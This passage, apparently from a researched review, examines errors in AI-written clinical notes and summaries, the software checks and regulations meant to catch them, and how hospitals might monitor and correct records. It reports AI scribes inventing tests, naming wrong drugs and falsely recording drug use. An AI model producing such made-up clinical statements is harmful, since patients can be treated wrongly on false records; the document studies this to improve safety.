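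*For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes dictated with older speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. When that kind of software gets a word wrong, the sentence often makes no sense, so a reader notices. A language model's mistakes are usually in well-formed sentences, so human review may not work as well for newer tools.

Omissions are hard to catch for a different reason, which is that the reviewer has to notice something missing from a draft that looks complete. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts and checked them against notes that six physicians had handwritten for the same patients without the tool. In 21 of the 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. They take this to mean that the items weren't very important. That may be right, but the result also suggests that a reviewer would often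 fail to add what the draft lacks.

### Why missed errors rarely cause harm

Most errors that clinicians miss don't matter much. A wrong date for a healed fracture can stay in a chart for decades without affecting anyone. Even a serious error harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, and a pharmacist, another doctor or the patient may notice it first.

A trial could detect no serious errors even if reviewers missed half of all errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, close to the rate Fox and colleagues found for scribes, and that reviewers catch 125 of them. If one in 25 of the remaining errors is serious, five of the 1,000 final records contain a serious error. Researchers who examined 58 of those records would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a serious error.

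If other people then notice half of the serious errors in time, two or three patients in every 1,000 remain exposed to harm, or about 100 a year in a hospital with 40,000 annual discharges. So serious problems could be uncommon, as the paediatric trial and the Stanford pilot reported, even if doctors miss most of the errors in front of them, as Biro and colleagues reported. Working out whether the tool made things better or worse would require the same figures for handwritten notes.

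Inherited errors may be worse than this average, because clinicians can also miss them in later checks. For example, a pharmacist who questions the knee patient's blood thinner and checks the chart will find the same embolism listed there.

### Tests in which the chart itself is wrong

Almost all of these studies tested errors in the AI's output and assumed the source was correct. In Qazi and colleagues' trials, the case descriptions were accurate and only ChatGPT's advice was wrong, so a doctor who ignored the advice still had everything needed for the right answer. In the paediatric trial, an addition counted as unsupported if the child's record did not back it up, so an outdated allergy that the model copied faithfully from the record would not have counted.

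Song and colleagues gave their model only the parts of the record that they considered consistently available and reliable, and left out fields likely to cause inconsistencies. Hospitals might do well to copy this approach, but it means that the physicians' good results come from drafts based on unusually clean sources.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* comes closest to testing inherited errors. Medical students acted out five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and a clinician, in which the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. The researchers ran the recordings through two commercial scribes and measured how many of the mistakes reached the notes, but they did not test whether a clinician would notice them. The two investigators who checked the notes were looking for the mistakes, whereas a clinician who spoke no Spanish would have had no reason to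 question a note that matched what the interpreter had said.

Nobody seems to have published a study in which clinicians review an AI summary of a chart that contains a known false statement. Such a study could use errors like those Grattan and colleagues verified against orders and drug logs, such as the false entry that quetiapine was on hold. Some clinicians would get the chart and an AI summary, others only the chart, and both groups would decide on treatment under ordinary time pressure. The researchers would count how many in each group acted on the false statement. Clinicians with a summary might do worse because they rarely open the drug log, or better because the summary leaves them time to check it.

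## Technical checks and what each can detect

Because busy clinicians miss many errors, some hospitals and researchers also use software to check what a model writes. Most of these checks compare the model's text with the patient's record. They can find much of what the model made up, but they usually miss errors copied from the record, because the text and the record agree.

A wrong dose is a good test case. Suppose nurses inject the knee patient with 40 mg of enoxaparin once a day after his operation to prevent clots. One ward note wrongly gives the dose as 80 mg twice a day, which is about what a man of his weight would get to treat a clot. The tool copies this into the discharge summary. If his family doctor continues the injections at that dose, the patient will get four times as much blood thinner as he should.

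### Links from each statement to its source

The simplest aid is a link from each statement to the passage it came from, like the links in NYU Langone's summaries. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe a tool that Duke University's health system built around such links. A user types a question, and a model plans the search, collects passages from notes, laboratory results and other data, and writes an answer with a citation for each claim. When it cites a note, the tool also shows the exact passage, so the reader doesn't have to search the document.

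In the trial, 20 doctors, nurses and other staff each worked through ten charts of unfamiliar patients, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record. The tasks included preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Senior physicians, who did not know which method produced each answer, rated completeness 0.84 points higher with Scout on a 0–10 scale. Accuracy was 0.2 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 0.6, so there may be no real difference. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a similar result for heart failure patients. Physicians answered 88.0% of questions correctly with AI summaries and 86.4% without.

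These results are encouraging for the tools, but they don't isolate the effect of the links, because nobody used Scout with its citations switched off. Participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, although the senior physicians' ratings didn't show this. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves.

A source link doesn't help detect an omission, because there is no statement to attach it to. It doesn't expose the wrong dose either, because the ward note it leads to also says 80 mg.

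### Checking every claim against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automate the work of following the links. *NEJM AI* published the final version of the study in December 2025, and the figures here come from the earlier preprint. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the summary into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock". Alternatively, the software splits it into whole sentences.
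2. The system breaks the patient's notes into facts in the same way and stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them, with the date and type of note.
4. A model acting as judge decides whether these facts support the claim, fail to support it or don't address it.

The claim about septic shock failed, because the nursing notes said that the patient had a breathing tube for a procedure.

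The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by a model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, and the majority label became the standard. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact matched this standard for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims.

VeriFact seems roughly as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims, which is still impressive for a tool that takes up no clinician time. The paper suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task, because its 92.7% is higher than 88.5%, the highest agreement between clinicians. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for single claims, on which VeriFact scored almost the same. The 88.5% also measures how often clinicians agreed with each other, whereas VeriFact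 was compared with a majority vote, which is easier to match because voting removes many individual mistakes. If two clinicians each match the majority 94% of the time, independently of each other, they will both match it only about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94). So a typical clinician measured as VeriFact was would probably score about 94% on single claims and, by the same reasoning, about 92% on sentences.

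The clinicians disagreed most about the errors. Agreement was only 34% on individual claims from the model's summaries that at least one of the three had marked "not supported". Agreement had to be lower for these claims because they exclude every claim that all three accepted, but 34% is low enough to show that the clinicians interpreted "not supported" differently. The same vagueness affects any software trained on such labels or scored against them.

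VeriFact did better when it retrieved more facts and when it searched the whole record instead of only the current stay. Listing the facts by date instead of relevance made no clear difference, which suggested to Chung and colleagues that the judge made little use of timing. That would be a weakness with the knee patient's chart, where the scan report came after the emergency note. Chung and colleagues warn that VeriFact can retrieve an old error and treat it as true even though a clinician has since corrected it, and that it cannot detect omissions.

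### How often the judge is wrong

The Duke team adapted VeriFact to monitor Scout, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Across 70 of Scout's outputs, the judge reported 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. The researchers then checked all 187 claims in five outputs by hand. The judge had accepted 170 claims, all correctly, but 11 of the 17 it had flagged were also supported by the chart. In several of these cases the judge had missed evidence that Scout correctly cited, and in others it had flagged a fair paraphrase.

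Six flags remained, two of them for true statements with inadequate citations. The real errors included outdated information that newer documents contradicted. An outdated statement is an inherited error, which a check against the record can catch if the record also contains the correction and the software finds it.

Five outputs are far too few to estimate the judge's error rate reliably. Still, the result casts doubt on other figures from similar software, including those for ChatEHR and the Mount Sinai summaries.

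The judge wrongly flagged only 11 of the 181 supported claims, or about 6%, but most of its flags were wrong because Scout made so few mistakes. If Scout improved until only three of 187 claims were unsupported, and the judge stayed the same, the judge would flag about 14 claims and be right about only three. Flags therefore become less reliable as the summary tool improves, unless the judge improves too.

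Using several models can improve the judge. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of summaries of cancer papers, adding judges reduced the number of hallucinated claims that passed as supported. Agreement with human experts was highest when four of the five models had to accept a claim. A stricter rule would presumably catch more hallucinations but raise more false alarms. The judges should probably also come from different developers. In the VeriFact preprint, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them, so it may have misread a note in the same way twice.

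Model judges can also rate a whole summary. *Artificial Authority*, a review of these judges in health care, describes one whose ratings of overall quality closely matched clinicians' ratings. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Such ratings are useful for comparing products but are unlikely to expose a single wrong dose, since Liu and colleagues found that one false diagnosis barely changed them.

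*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* checks summaries against key facts that clinicians list for each case. A jury of models decides by majority vote whether a summary includes them. The jury's agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a single expert's was 0.67. Because clinicians write the list, this method could catch an inherited error that one of them recognised, for instance if the doctor who had seen the scan listed "no embolism" as a key fact. But somebody has to write a list for every case, so the method suits testing a tool better than checking each summary.

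### Looking for what is missing

OmitEHR looks for omissions in AI summaries. For a new hospital stay, it ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician would be to include it in a summary. It then uses a language model to check whether the AI summary covers each of the top 100, and flags those not covered as possible omissions for a clinician to review. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents per summary.

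Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's candidate omissions. At least one considered 56.4% of them meaningful, and both considered 28.4% meaningful. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of the trained model to judge importance, these figures fell to 33.2% and 6.8%. OmitEHR therefore works better than asking a general model what matters, but a clinician using it would still reject roughly four to seven in ten suggestions.

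The study does not show how many omissions the software misses, but the top 100 contained only about half of the sentences reflected in clinicians' own summaries. Many of the other sentences probably repeated the same facts, but some could contain an important fact stated nowhere else.

OmitEHR could also lead clinicians to restore an inherited error. It was trained on summaries that clinicians wrote, some of which presumably repeated copied errors. If an AI summary rightly left out the knee patient's embolism, the software might list "possible pulmonary embolism" as a missing serious diagnosis, and a hurried clinician might add it. It might equally list the negative scan, if the notes mention it. Lin and colleagues tested neither possibility.

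### What it takes to catch an inherited error

A claim-by-claim check compares each claim in the summary with the record. If the ward note and the summary both give a dose of 80 mg twice a day, the claim passes, even if the note is wrong. A more capable judge would also pass it, probably with more confidence, because the match is exact.

Copying makes this worse, because if the next three days' notes repeat the dose, the software retrieves four supporting passages instead of one. In an example from the VeriFact paper, the judge accepts a diagnosis of chronic lung disease because "multiple entries" support it. That diagnosis may well have been right, but the judge would accept an error for the same reason if one doctor made it and three others copied it.

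To reject the dose, a check needs some reason to doubt the note, and there are three places to find one:

- *Independent evidence.* The nurses' log shows 40 mg once a day. It counts as independent because the nurses recorded what they gave and did not copy it from the note.
- *A contradiction within the notes.* The surgeon's operation note might say "enoxaparin 40 mg daily", in which case one of the two notes must be wrong or out of date.
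- *Medical implausibility.* A dose of 800 mg would be absurd for any patient, so a model could object without knowing anything else about him.

The dose of 80 mg twice a day is ordinary for somebody with a clot. For a man recovering from a knee replacement with no history of clots, it looks too high, and a good model might question it. But if his chart still wrongly lists a pulmonary embolism, that inherited error makes the second one, the high dose, seem reasonable.

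If the log is unavailable, the notes agree and the dose is plausible, software that works from those notes cannot detect that the dose is wrong. Somebody who remembers what happened would have to notice the error.

### Finding errors in the note itself

Some researchers have tested whether models can find a planted error in a note without another document to compare it with. The main test is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,848 short clinical texts. Each text is either correct or contains one error, in a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug, the next step in care or the organism causing an infection.

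Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, into which annotators inserted a wrong answer. One describes a man with an overactive enzyme and gives his diagnosis as homocystinuria instead of gout. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in the Seattle area. In half of these, medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

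*MEDEC* therefore tests for implausible statements and contradictions, which are two of the three ways to catch an inherited error. None of its hospital notes contains a planted error that is consistent with the rest of the note, so a model could score very well on it and still miss the error in the knee patient's dose.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested newer models. It also used a second model to analyse the first one's mistakes and rewrite its instructions. The table shows how often each checker correctly decided whether a text contained an error.

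| Checker | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, original instructions | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, rewritten instructions | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original instructions | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |

About half of the test texts contain an error, so guessing would score about 50%. With rewritten instructions, GPT-5 beat one of the two doctors overall, but both doctors beat it on the real hospital notes. The doctors reviewed only 569 of the 925 test texts, so the comparison is approximate. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may score higher.

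In *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model look for an error separately, and a third decides between them when their answers differ. This raised one model's score from 69.6% to 77.0%, slightly below GPT-5's best result with a single set of instructions.

*MedErrBench* (2026), a newer test in English, Arabic and Chinese, criticises *MEDEC* for using one language and covering too few types of error. Neither test is much like a hospital chart, where a note may contain several errors and the evidence against them may be in another document.

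#### Why false alarms matter more on a ward

With the original instructions, the open model Qwen3-32B flagged 76.2% of the exam-based texts that contained no error. The rewritten instructions told models to be conservative and to accept reasonable differences in medical practice. They greatly reduced false alarms, but the models missed slightly more real errors.

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that a share *p* of notes contains an error, and that the detector flags a share *s* of those notes and a share *f* of the correct ones. The share of flags that are right, known as the *positive predictive value*, is:

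(*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

A detector that flags 80% of the notes with errors and 20% of the correct ones would score close to the best result on *MEDEC*. Half of the notes in that test contain an error, so 80% of the detector's flags would be right. Among 1,000 notes from a ward where 5% contain a serious error, it would flag 40 of the 50 notes with errors and 190 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of those 230 flags, or 17%, would be right. If 1% of notes had a serious error, about 4% of the flags would be right.

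At an error rate of 5%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 4% of correct notes, instead of 20%, for half its flags to be right. A warning to look harder for errors would probably raise the false-flag rate.

The 5% is an assumption, and it depends on what counts as an error. Most of the residents' notes that Grattan and colleagues checked contained an error of some kind. A detector that flagged every outdated phrase in those notes would rarely be wrong, but it would flag nearly every note, and clinicians would soon stop reading the flags because there were too many.

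### Comparing notes with drug logs and test results

Hospitals store some information as structured data, with separate fields for items such as a drug, its dose and the time a nurse gave it. Software can compare these fields with the notes. For example, it would extract "enoxaparin, 80 mg, twice a day" from a ward note, match the drug's brand and generic names, find the doses nurses recorded around the same date, and report any mismatch. A language model is useful for the extraction because doctors describe drugs in many ways, but ordinary software can do the comparison.

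Grattan and colleagues' intensive care study is the best evidence that this could work, because its reviewer caught errors such as the quetiapine entry in this way. An automatic version would have to match the reviewer's judgement about which mismatches counted.

VeriFact made no such comparison. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) released the material that VeriFact used as its standard, which consists entirely of notes and written reports. Scout does search structured data, but the Duke study does not report how often this exposed an error in a note.

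Timing causes many of the difficulties. If a doctor changes a dose at noon, the morning's note and the evening's log can differ and both be right. A drug marked "on hold" may be paused only until the next day. The software needs a rule, based on the time between two entries, for when a difference counts as a discrepancy, and a strict rule will raise more false alarms.

Many statements also have nothing to compare them with. No database field records whether a patient's hand hurts or whether he had a clot ten years ago in another country. Nurses also keep no log once the knee patient goes home and injects himself. A prescription shows what a doctor meant him to take, which may differ from what he took.

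Structured data can also share the note's error. If the doctor had mistakenly ordered 80 mg twice a day and the nurses had given it, the note, the order and the log would all agree. The record would be accurate, but comparing documents wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would be in the treatment itself.

### Labels on AI-written text

A label could show which passages a model wrote, so that later tools can treat them differently. A tool writing the knee patient's January discharge summary might skip the AI-written October summary and read the emergency note and scan report instead. Or it might count three AI summaries of the same note as one piece of evidence.

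Smith and Judeh want hospitals to keep a more detailed record than a label, showing each AI draft, the changes people made to it, who approved it and which version of the model produced the text. This would show whether the word "known" came from the model or the surgeon. They present no trial data for the proposal.

A label helps only if the next reader or tool uses it. The false entry in the London man's record was marked "generated by Annie AI", but he still received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. Labels are also hard to apply to mixed text. If a model drafts a paragraph and a doctor rewrites half of it, a single label for the paragraph will be partly wrong.

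Discounting everything a model wrote would also waste information. An ambient scribe may record a symptom that the patient mentioned and nobody else wrote down. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, summaries hardly changed when a model reworded human notes without altering their content, so who wrote a passage seems a poor guide to whether it is true. A doctor typed the wrong dose in the ward note, so that note would have no label, and a tool that gave more weight to human text would be more likely to treat the dose as correct.

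### The wrong dose, check by check

The table shows how each check would probably treat the dose in the discharge summary. In the middle column, the software has only the notes, which all agree. In the right-hand column, it also has the nurses' log.

| Check | Notes only | Notes and nurses' log |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | Leads to the same dose in the ward note | The same, unless the reader also opens the log |
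| Claim-by-claim check with a model as judge | Passes the dose | Flags it if the software retrieves the log entry and the judge does not simply side with the notes |
| Omission detection | Finds nothing missing | The same for OmitEHR, which reads only notes |
| Error detection in the note | Passes the dose if the chart still lists an embolism; might question it otherwise | The same, because the detector reads only the note |
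| Comparison with structured data | Has nothing to compare | Flags the mismatch |
| AI label | None, because a doctor wrote the note | None |

If the model had invented the 80 mg, the first two checks would work well even without the log, because the ward note would give a different dose.

### Flagging a conflict or correcting it

When the log is available, a tool could write "80 mg twice a day", as the ward note does, or "40 mg once a day", as the log does. The log's dose is the correct one, so a summary that gives a single dose cannot be both correct and faithful to the note. If the tool wrote 40 mg and a claim-by-claim check compared the summary with the notes alone, the check would mark the correct dose as unsupported. Chung and colleagues suggest that developers could use VeriFact's scores to reject and revise a draft before a clinician sees it. If a hospital did this automatically,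 the revision might restore the wrong dose.

Letting the tool correct the dose silently, even when the evidence is good, risks many wrong corrections. The hypothetical detector on the ward flagged 190 correct notes and 40 incorrect ones, so a tool that rewrote every flagged note would damage far more notes than it repaired.

Models also sometimes find a real error and replace it with another. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a correction gives hepatitis A as the cause of symptoms when the right answer is the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni*. Nearly every word matches the correct sentence, so measures of shared wording give it a high score. Ma and colleagues' own system scored 0.724 out of 1 for shared words, but 0.554 on a measure that gives extra weight to key medical terms.

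The documents may also not show which side of a conflict is right. The surgeon may have intended 80 mg twice a day because he believed the man had had a clot, and the nurses may have given too little. In that case the mismatch is evidence of a treatment error, and a tool that adopted the dose in the log without flagging the mismatch would hide the error from the only people who could resolve it.

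A silent correction would also leave the ward note unchanged, so the next tool to read the chart could pick up the 80 mg again. Similarly, in Hirschtick's case, later doctors could keep finding the false record of an embolism after one of them had refuted it.

When two records conflict, researchers and hospitals often prefer a flag that shows both: "Ward note of 12 January: enoxaparin 80 mg twice a day. Nurses' log: 40 mg once a day." Both statements are faithful to their sources, and the reader learns that one of them needs attention. Smith and Judeh favour handling such conflicts through the query process that US hospitals already use, in which documentation staff ask the responsible clinician to clarify the record. The clinician can then correct the note itself, so that later summaries start from the right dose.

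Somebody has to spend time reviewing each flag, and most flags may turn out to be wrong. A hospital could reduce this burden by flagging only conflicts that would change a patient's treatment. For example, it would flag a fourfold difference in the dose of a blood thinner, but not a disagreement about the year of an old appendix operation.

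## Rules, monitoring and responsibility

When software flags that the ward note and the nurses' log disagree about the knee patient's enoxaparin, someone has to find out which is right, correct the note and trace any documents that repeat it. Regulators leave most of this work to clinicians and hospitals, and many of their rules for medical software cover summary tools only partly or not at all.

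### US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

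- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

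A chart summary that suggested a blood thinner and showed the notes behind the suggestion could meet all four criteria. In one of the guidance's examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, if a clinician reviews and finalises the draft. If the tool analysed the scan itself, it would stay under FDA oversight.

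The guidance does not focus on tools that draft notes but make no recommendations. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the US hospital system MedStar Health, says no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software (quoted in HealthDay, 2026).

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the tool's intended use and patients, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they built and validated it. The agency also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to The National Law Review. Considering urgency is sensible because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review much.

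But reviewing the basis of a recommendation can't expose an error in that basis, such as the outdated line in the knee patient's emergency note. Under the guidance, studies and guidelines should be the kind of information that somebody has independently verified as accurate and complete. The guidance has no similar test for whether a patient's own notes are correct.

### US transparency rules

A second set of US rules comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a voluntary certification programme for record software. Its HTI-1 rule required certified developers to provide plain-language information about their decision-support tools by the end of 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items, covering how the developer built,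 validated and maintained each tool. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this disclosure, often called a model card, to a nutrition label.

The ONC rule probably covered language models that a certified developer supplied and clinicians used to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. A summary tool that Epic built into its records software would therefore probably have needed a model card, while an AI scribe from an independent company might not have.

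ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025 and has now made the change final. Its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. According to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), from 28 December 2026 the rule removes all the model card items and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC scaled back much of the rest of its proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but kept this change.

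While the rule was still a proposal, HealthDay reported that regulators argued few clinicians had looked at the model cards. The American Hospital Association replied that the information was critical for trust and patient safety. Both may be right. A model card describes a product, not an individual patient, so the surgeon could not have learned from it about one outdated line. It was more useful to a hospital deciding what to buy, which could have checked it for evidence that the developer had tested the tool on charts containing errors.

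Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out that developers still have duties under FDA rules, where those apply, and under nondiscrimination law. A large hospital system can probably insist on disclosure, but a clinic with three doctors has little bargaining power.

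### Europe and England

In the European Union, the rules for a tool depend largely on what its manufacturer says it is for. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment. The AI Act generally classes such devices as high-risk, a category with duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but those duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

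A summariser sold to help doctors choose treatments would probably fall under both laws. The same software sold only to save typing might fall outside the device rules, and therefore outside this route into the high-risk class, even though a surgeon could still use its summaries to choose a blood thinner.

NHS England issued guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) cites it as an example of stronger rules. Under the guidance, NHS organisations should use only scribes registered with the UK's medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices, and vendors must meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. Tools that only summarise existing charts are not scribes, so their makers would have to consult general device law.

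A registered scribe has a company responsible for it, but registration doesn't guarantee that anyone independent has checked its notes. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally assess these devices themselves.

### How 20 scribes passed Ontario's tests

Ontario did test scribes before approving them. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval:

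- Nine scribes made things up. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and the invented statements included "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

Every approved scribe made at least one of these kinds of error. The percentages are shares of vendors, not of notes, so 60% means that scribes from 12 of the 20 vendors named the wrong drug at least once. Two recordings are too few to rank the products, but a wrong drug is a serious error, and it is a bad sign that so many vendors' scribes made it in such a short test.

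The test also did not compare the scribes with doctors. A study for the US Veterans Health Administration did compare notes from 11 scribes with human-written notes, using five simulated scenarios. HealthDay reports that the scribes did worse and that the researchers were especially concerned about omissions.

The Ontario scribes passed mainly because of how the agency scored the bids. In the first stage, vendors only had to declare that their products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. In the second stage, vendors needed 371 of 530 points, with no minimum for any single criterion. The table shows some of the criteria.

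| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Range of note formats and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

The scoring made a local office nearly essential, but vendors could pass without producing accurate notes. A vendor with no points for accuracy could still score 510. If it also got nothing for bias controls or system security, it could score 407 and pass comfortably. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would need full marks on everything else to reach exactly 371.

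The vendors also produced their notes offline and submitted them with a declaration that they were unedited. A vendor could have run a recording several times and chosen the best result, so the true error rates may be higher than those measured.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said the errors occurred while officials were reviewing the scribes, not during use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but officials approved the scribes after seeing these results. Real consultations also tend to be noisier than test recordings.

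Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying that the balance was appropriate. A high enough minimum would solve most of the problem. The auditor also wanted AI scribes to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note, but the agency promised only to find out whether this was feasible. The confirmation would show who was responsible for a note, but a doctor could give it without reading the note.

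Clinicians can choose their own tools, as the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes, so doctors don't have to use an approved scribe. The auditor follows up on recommendations after two and five years, and most of these products will probably have changed greatly by then.

### What a hospital could measure

A test before purchase can't show how a tool will perform on a hospital's own charts, or after the vendor updates the model. Smith and Judeh propose that hospitals regularly sample finished records and have a clinician or documentation specialist judge each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The *unsupported-statement rate* is then:

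unsupported ÷ (supported + unsupported)

The rate excludes indeterminate statements, which are reported separately. If a sample of 1,000 statements contains 960 supported, 20 unsupported and 20 indeterminate, the rate is 20 ÷ 980, or about 2%. The margin of error would be roughly one percentage point either way, and more if errors cluster in a few notes. A sample of this size is large enough to detect an update that triples the rate, but too small to detect one that raises it by a quarter.

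If the rate passes a limit set in advance, or keeps rising, the hospital would review the tool's settings, narrow its use or pause it. Setting the limit in advance is a good feature of the proposal, because a popular tool is easier to stop using if everyone has already agreed on what counts as failure.

Checking only the finished record does not show where an error came from. For that, the hospital also has to keep the draft and compare it with the source. In the knee patient's case, each comparison would reveal something different:

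| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Draft with source | The tool changed "possible" to "known" |
| Final note with draft | The surgeon did not correct it |
| Final note with source | The error is still in the record |
| Source with independent evidence | The scan had ruled out the embolism |

The unsupported-statement rate depends on the third comparison, so it doesn't count errors that the tool copied faithfully. To estimate the propagation rate, a hospital would also need the fourth comparison, at least for a small sample of charts. This takes more work because someone has to look up scans, orders and drug logs, as Grattan and colleagues' reviewer did.

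Smith and Judeh also suggest measuring omissions, major corrections after a clinician's review, and how well reviewers find errors in standard cases with and without AI. The last measure is meant to detect whether people are losing the ability to review records unaided.

Smith and Judeh would concentrate these checks between coding and billing, when the record is nearly complete and people can still correct it. That is a reasonable time to stop an error from reaching the next tool, but it is often too late to protect the patient during the same stay. The knee patient might already be at home injecting the wrong dose. Smith and Judeh accept that some errors need checking at the bedside, and that review before billing is not worth its cost everywhere.

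### Why counting edits is not enough

Vendors can measure edits much more easily than errors. According to HealthDay, Abridge told the news service KFF Health News that after releasing a model it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. It also tests new versions against old ones. Edits are useful for finding out what annoys clinicians, but they don't capture errors that clinicians miss.

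Suppose 100 drafts contain 20 errors and clinicians correct 12, leaving 8. The vendor then releases an update that produces smoother drafts but makes 30 errors per 100. Clinicians trust the smoother drafts more and again correct only 12, leaving 18. The edit count has not changed, but more than twice as many errors now reach the record. If clinicians had corrected only 10, the vendor might have taken the fall in edits as an improvement.

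Doctors also make many edits that have nothing to do with errors, such as shortening sentences or changing the tone. Clinicians can edit a draft and still leave the error in it, as the simulation with drafted replies showed.

Corrections made after a clinician signs the note are better evidence of harm, because they show errors that got past review. They can also reveal inherited errors, for instance when a patient objects to a diagnosis he never had. But they capture only errors that somebody noticed. A hospital that makes it easier for patients to report mistakes will see more corrections, and might wrongly conclude that its tool has got worse.

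### Correcting a known error

In the United States, patients can ask a provider to amend their records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The provider normally has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it. If it refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement.

The first of these grounds could apply to the knee patient. The emergency doctor suspected an embolism in March, so the hospital could argue that "possible pulmonary embolism" accurately records her thinking. The patient's better argument is that the entry is incomplete without the scan result.

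Even if the hospital agrees to a correction, it does not have to delete the original line and can instead attach the correction or link to it. Keeping the line is useful because later readers may need to know what earlier doctors believed when they chose a treatment. But a summary tool that retrieves the line without the correction will repeat the error. A correction is safest if it sits beside the original words and states the fact directly, for example "CT of 3 March showed no pulmonary embolism".

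The hospital must also tell anyone the patient names about the correction, along with anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms him. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and generally requires the organisation to tell those it sent the data to. These rules work only if the hospital knows where the error went. For the knee patient, it would have to find the October summary, the letters based on it, the anaesthetist's note and the January discharge summary. Some of these are in other organisations' systems, which the hospital can't edit.

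An Australian case from 2026 shows that finding an error can depend on the patient. Rebecca Green had agreed to let her urologist use AI to document an appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. It said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green told Australia's ABC, whose report Gefen retells, that she had never taken them.

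The false claim was therefore already part of a medical explanation. A doctor who believed it might have stopped looking for another cause of the bleeding. Green was also receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared a record of illegal drug use could damage her case.

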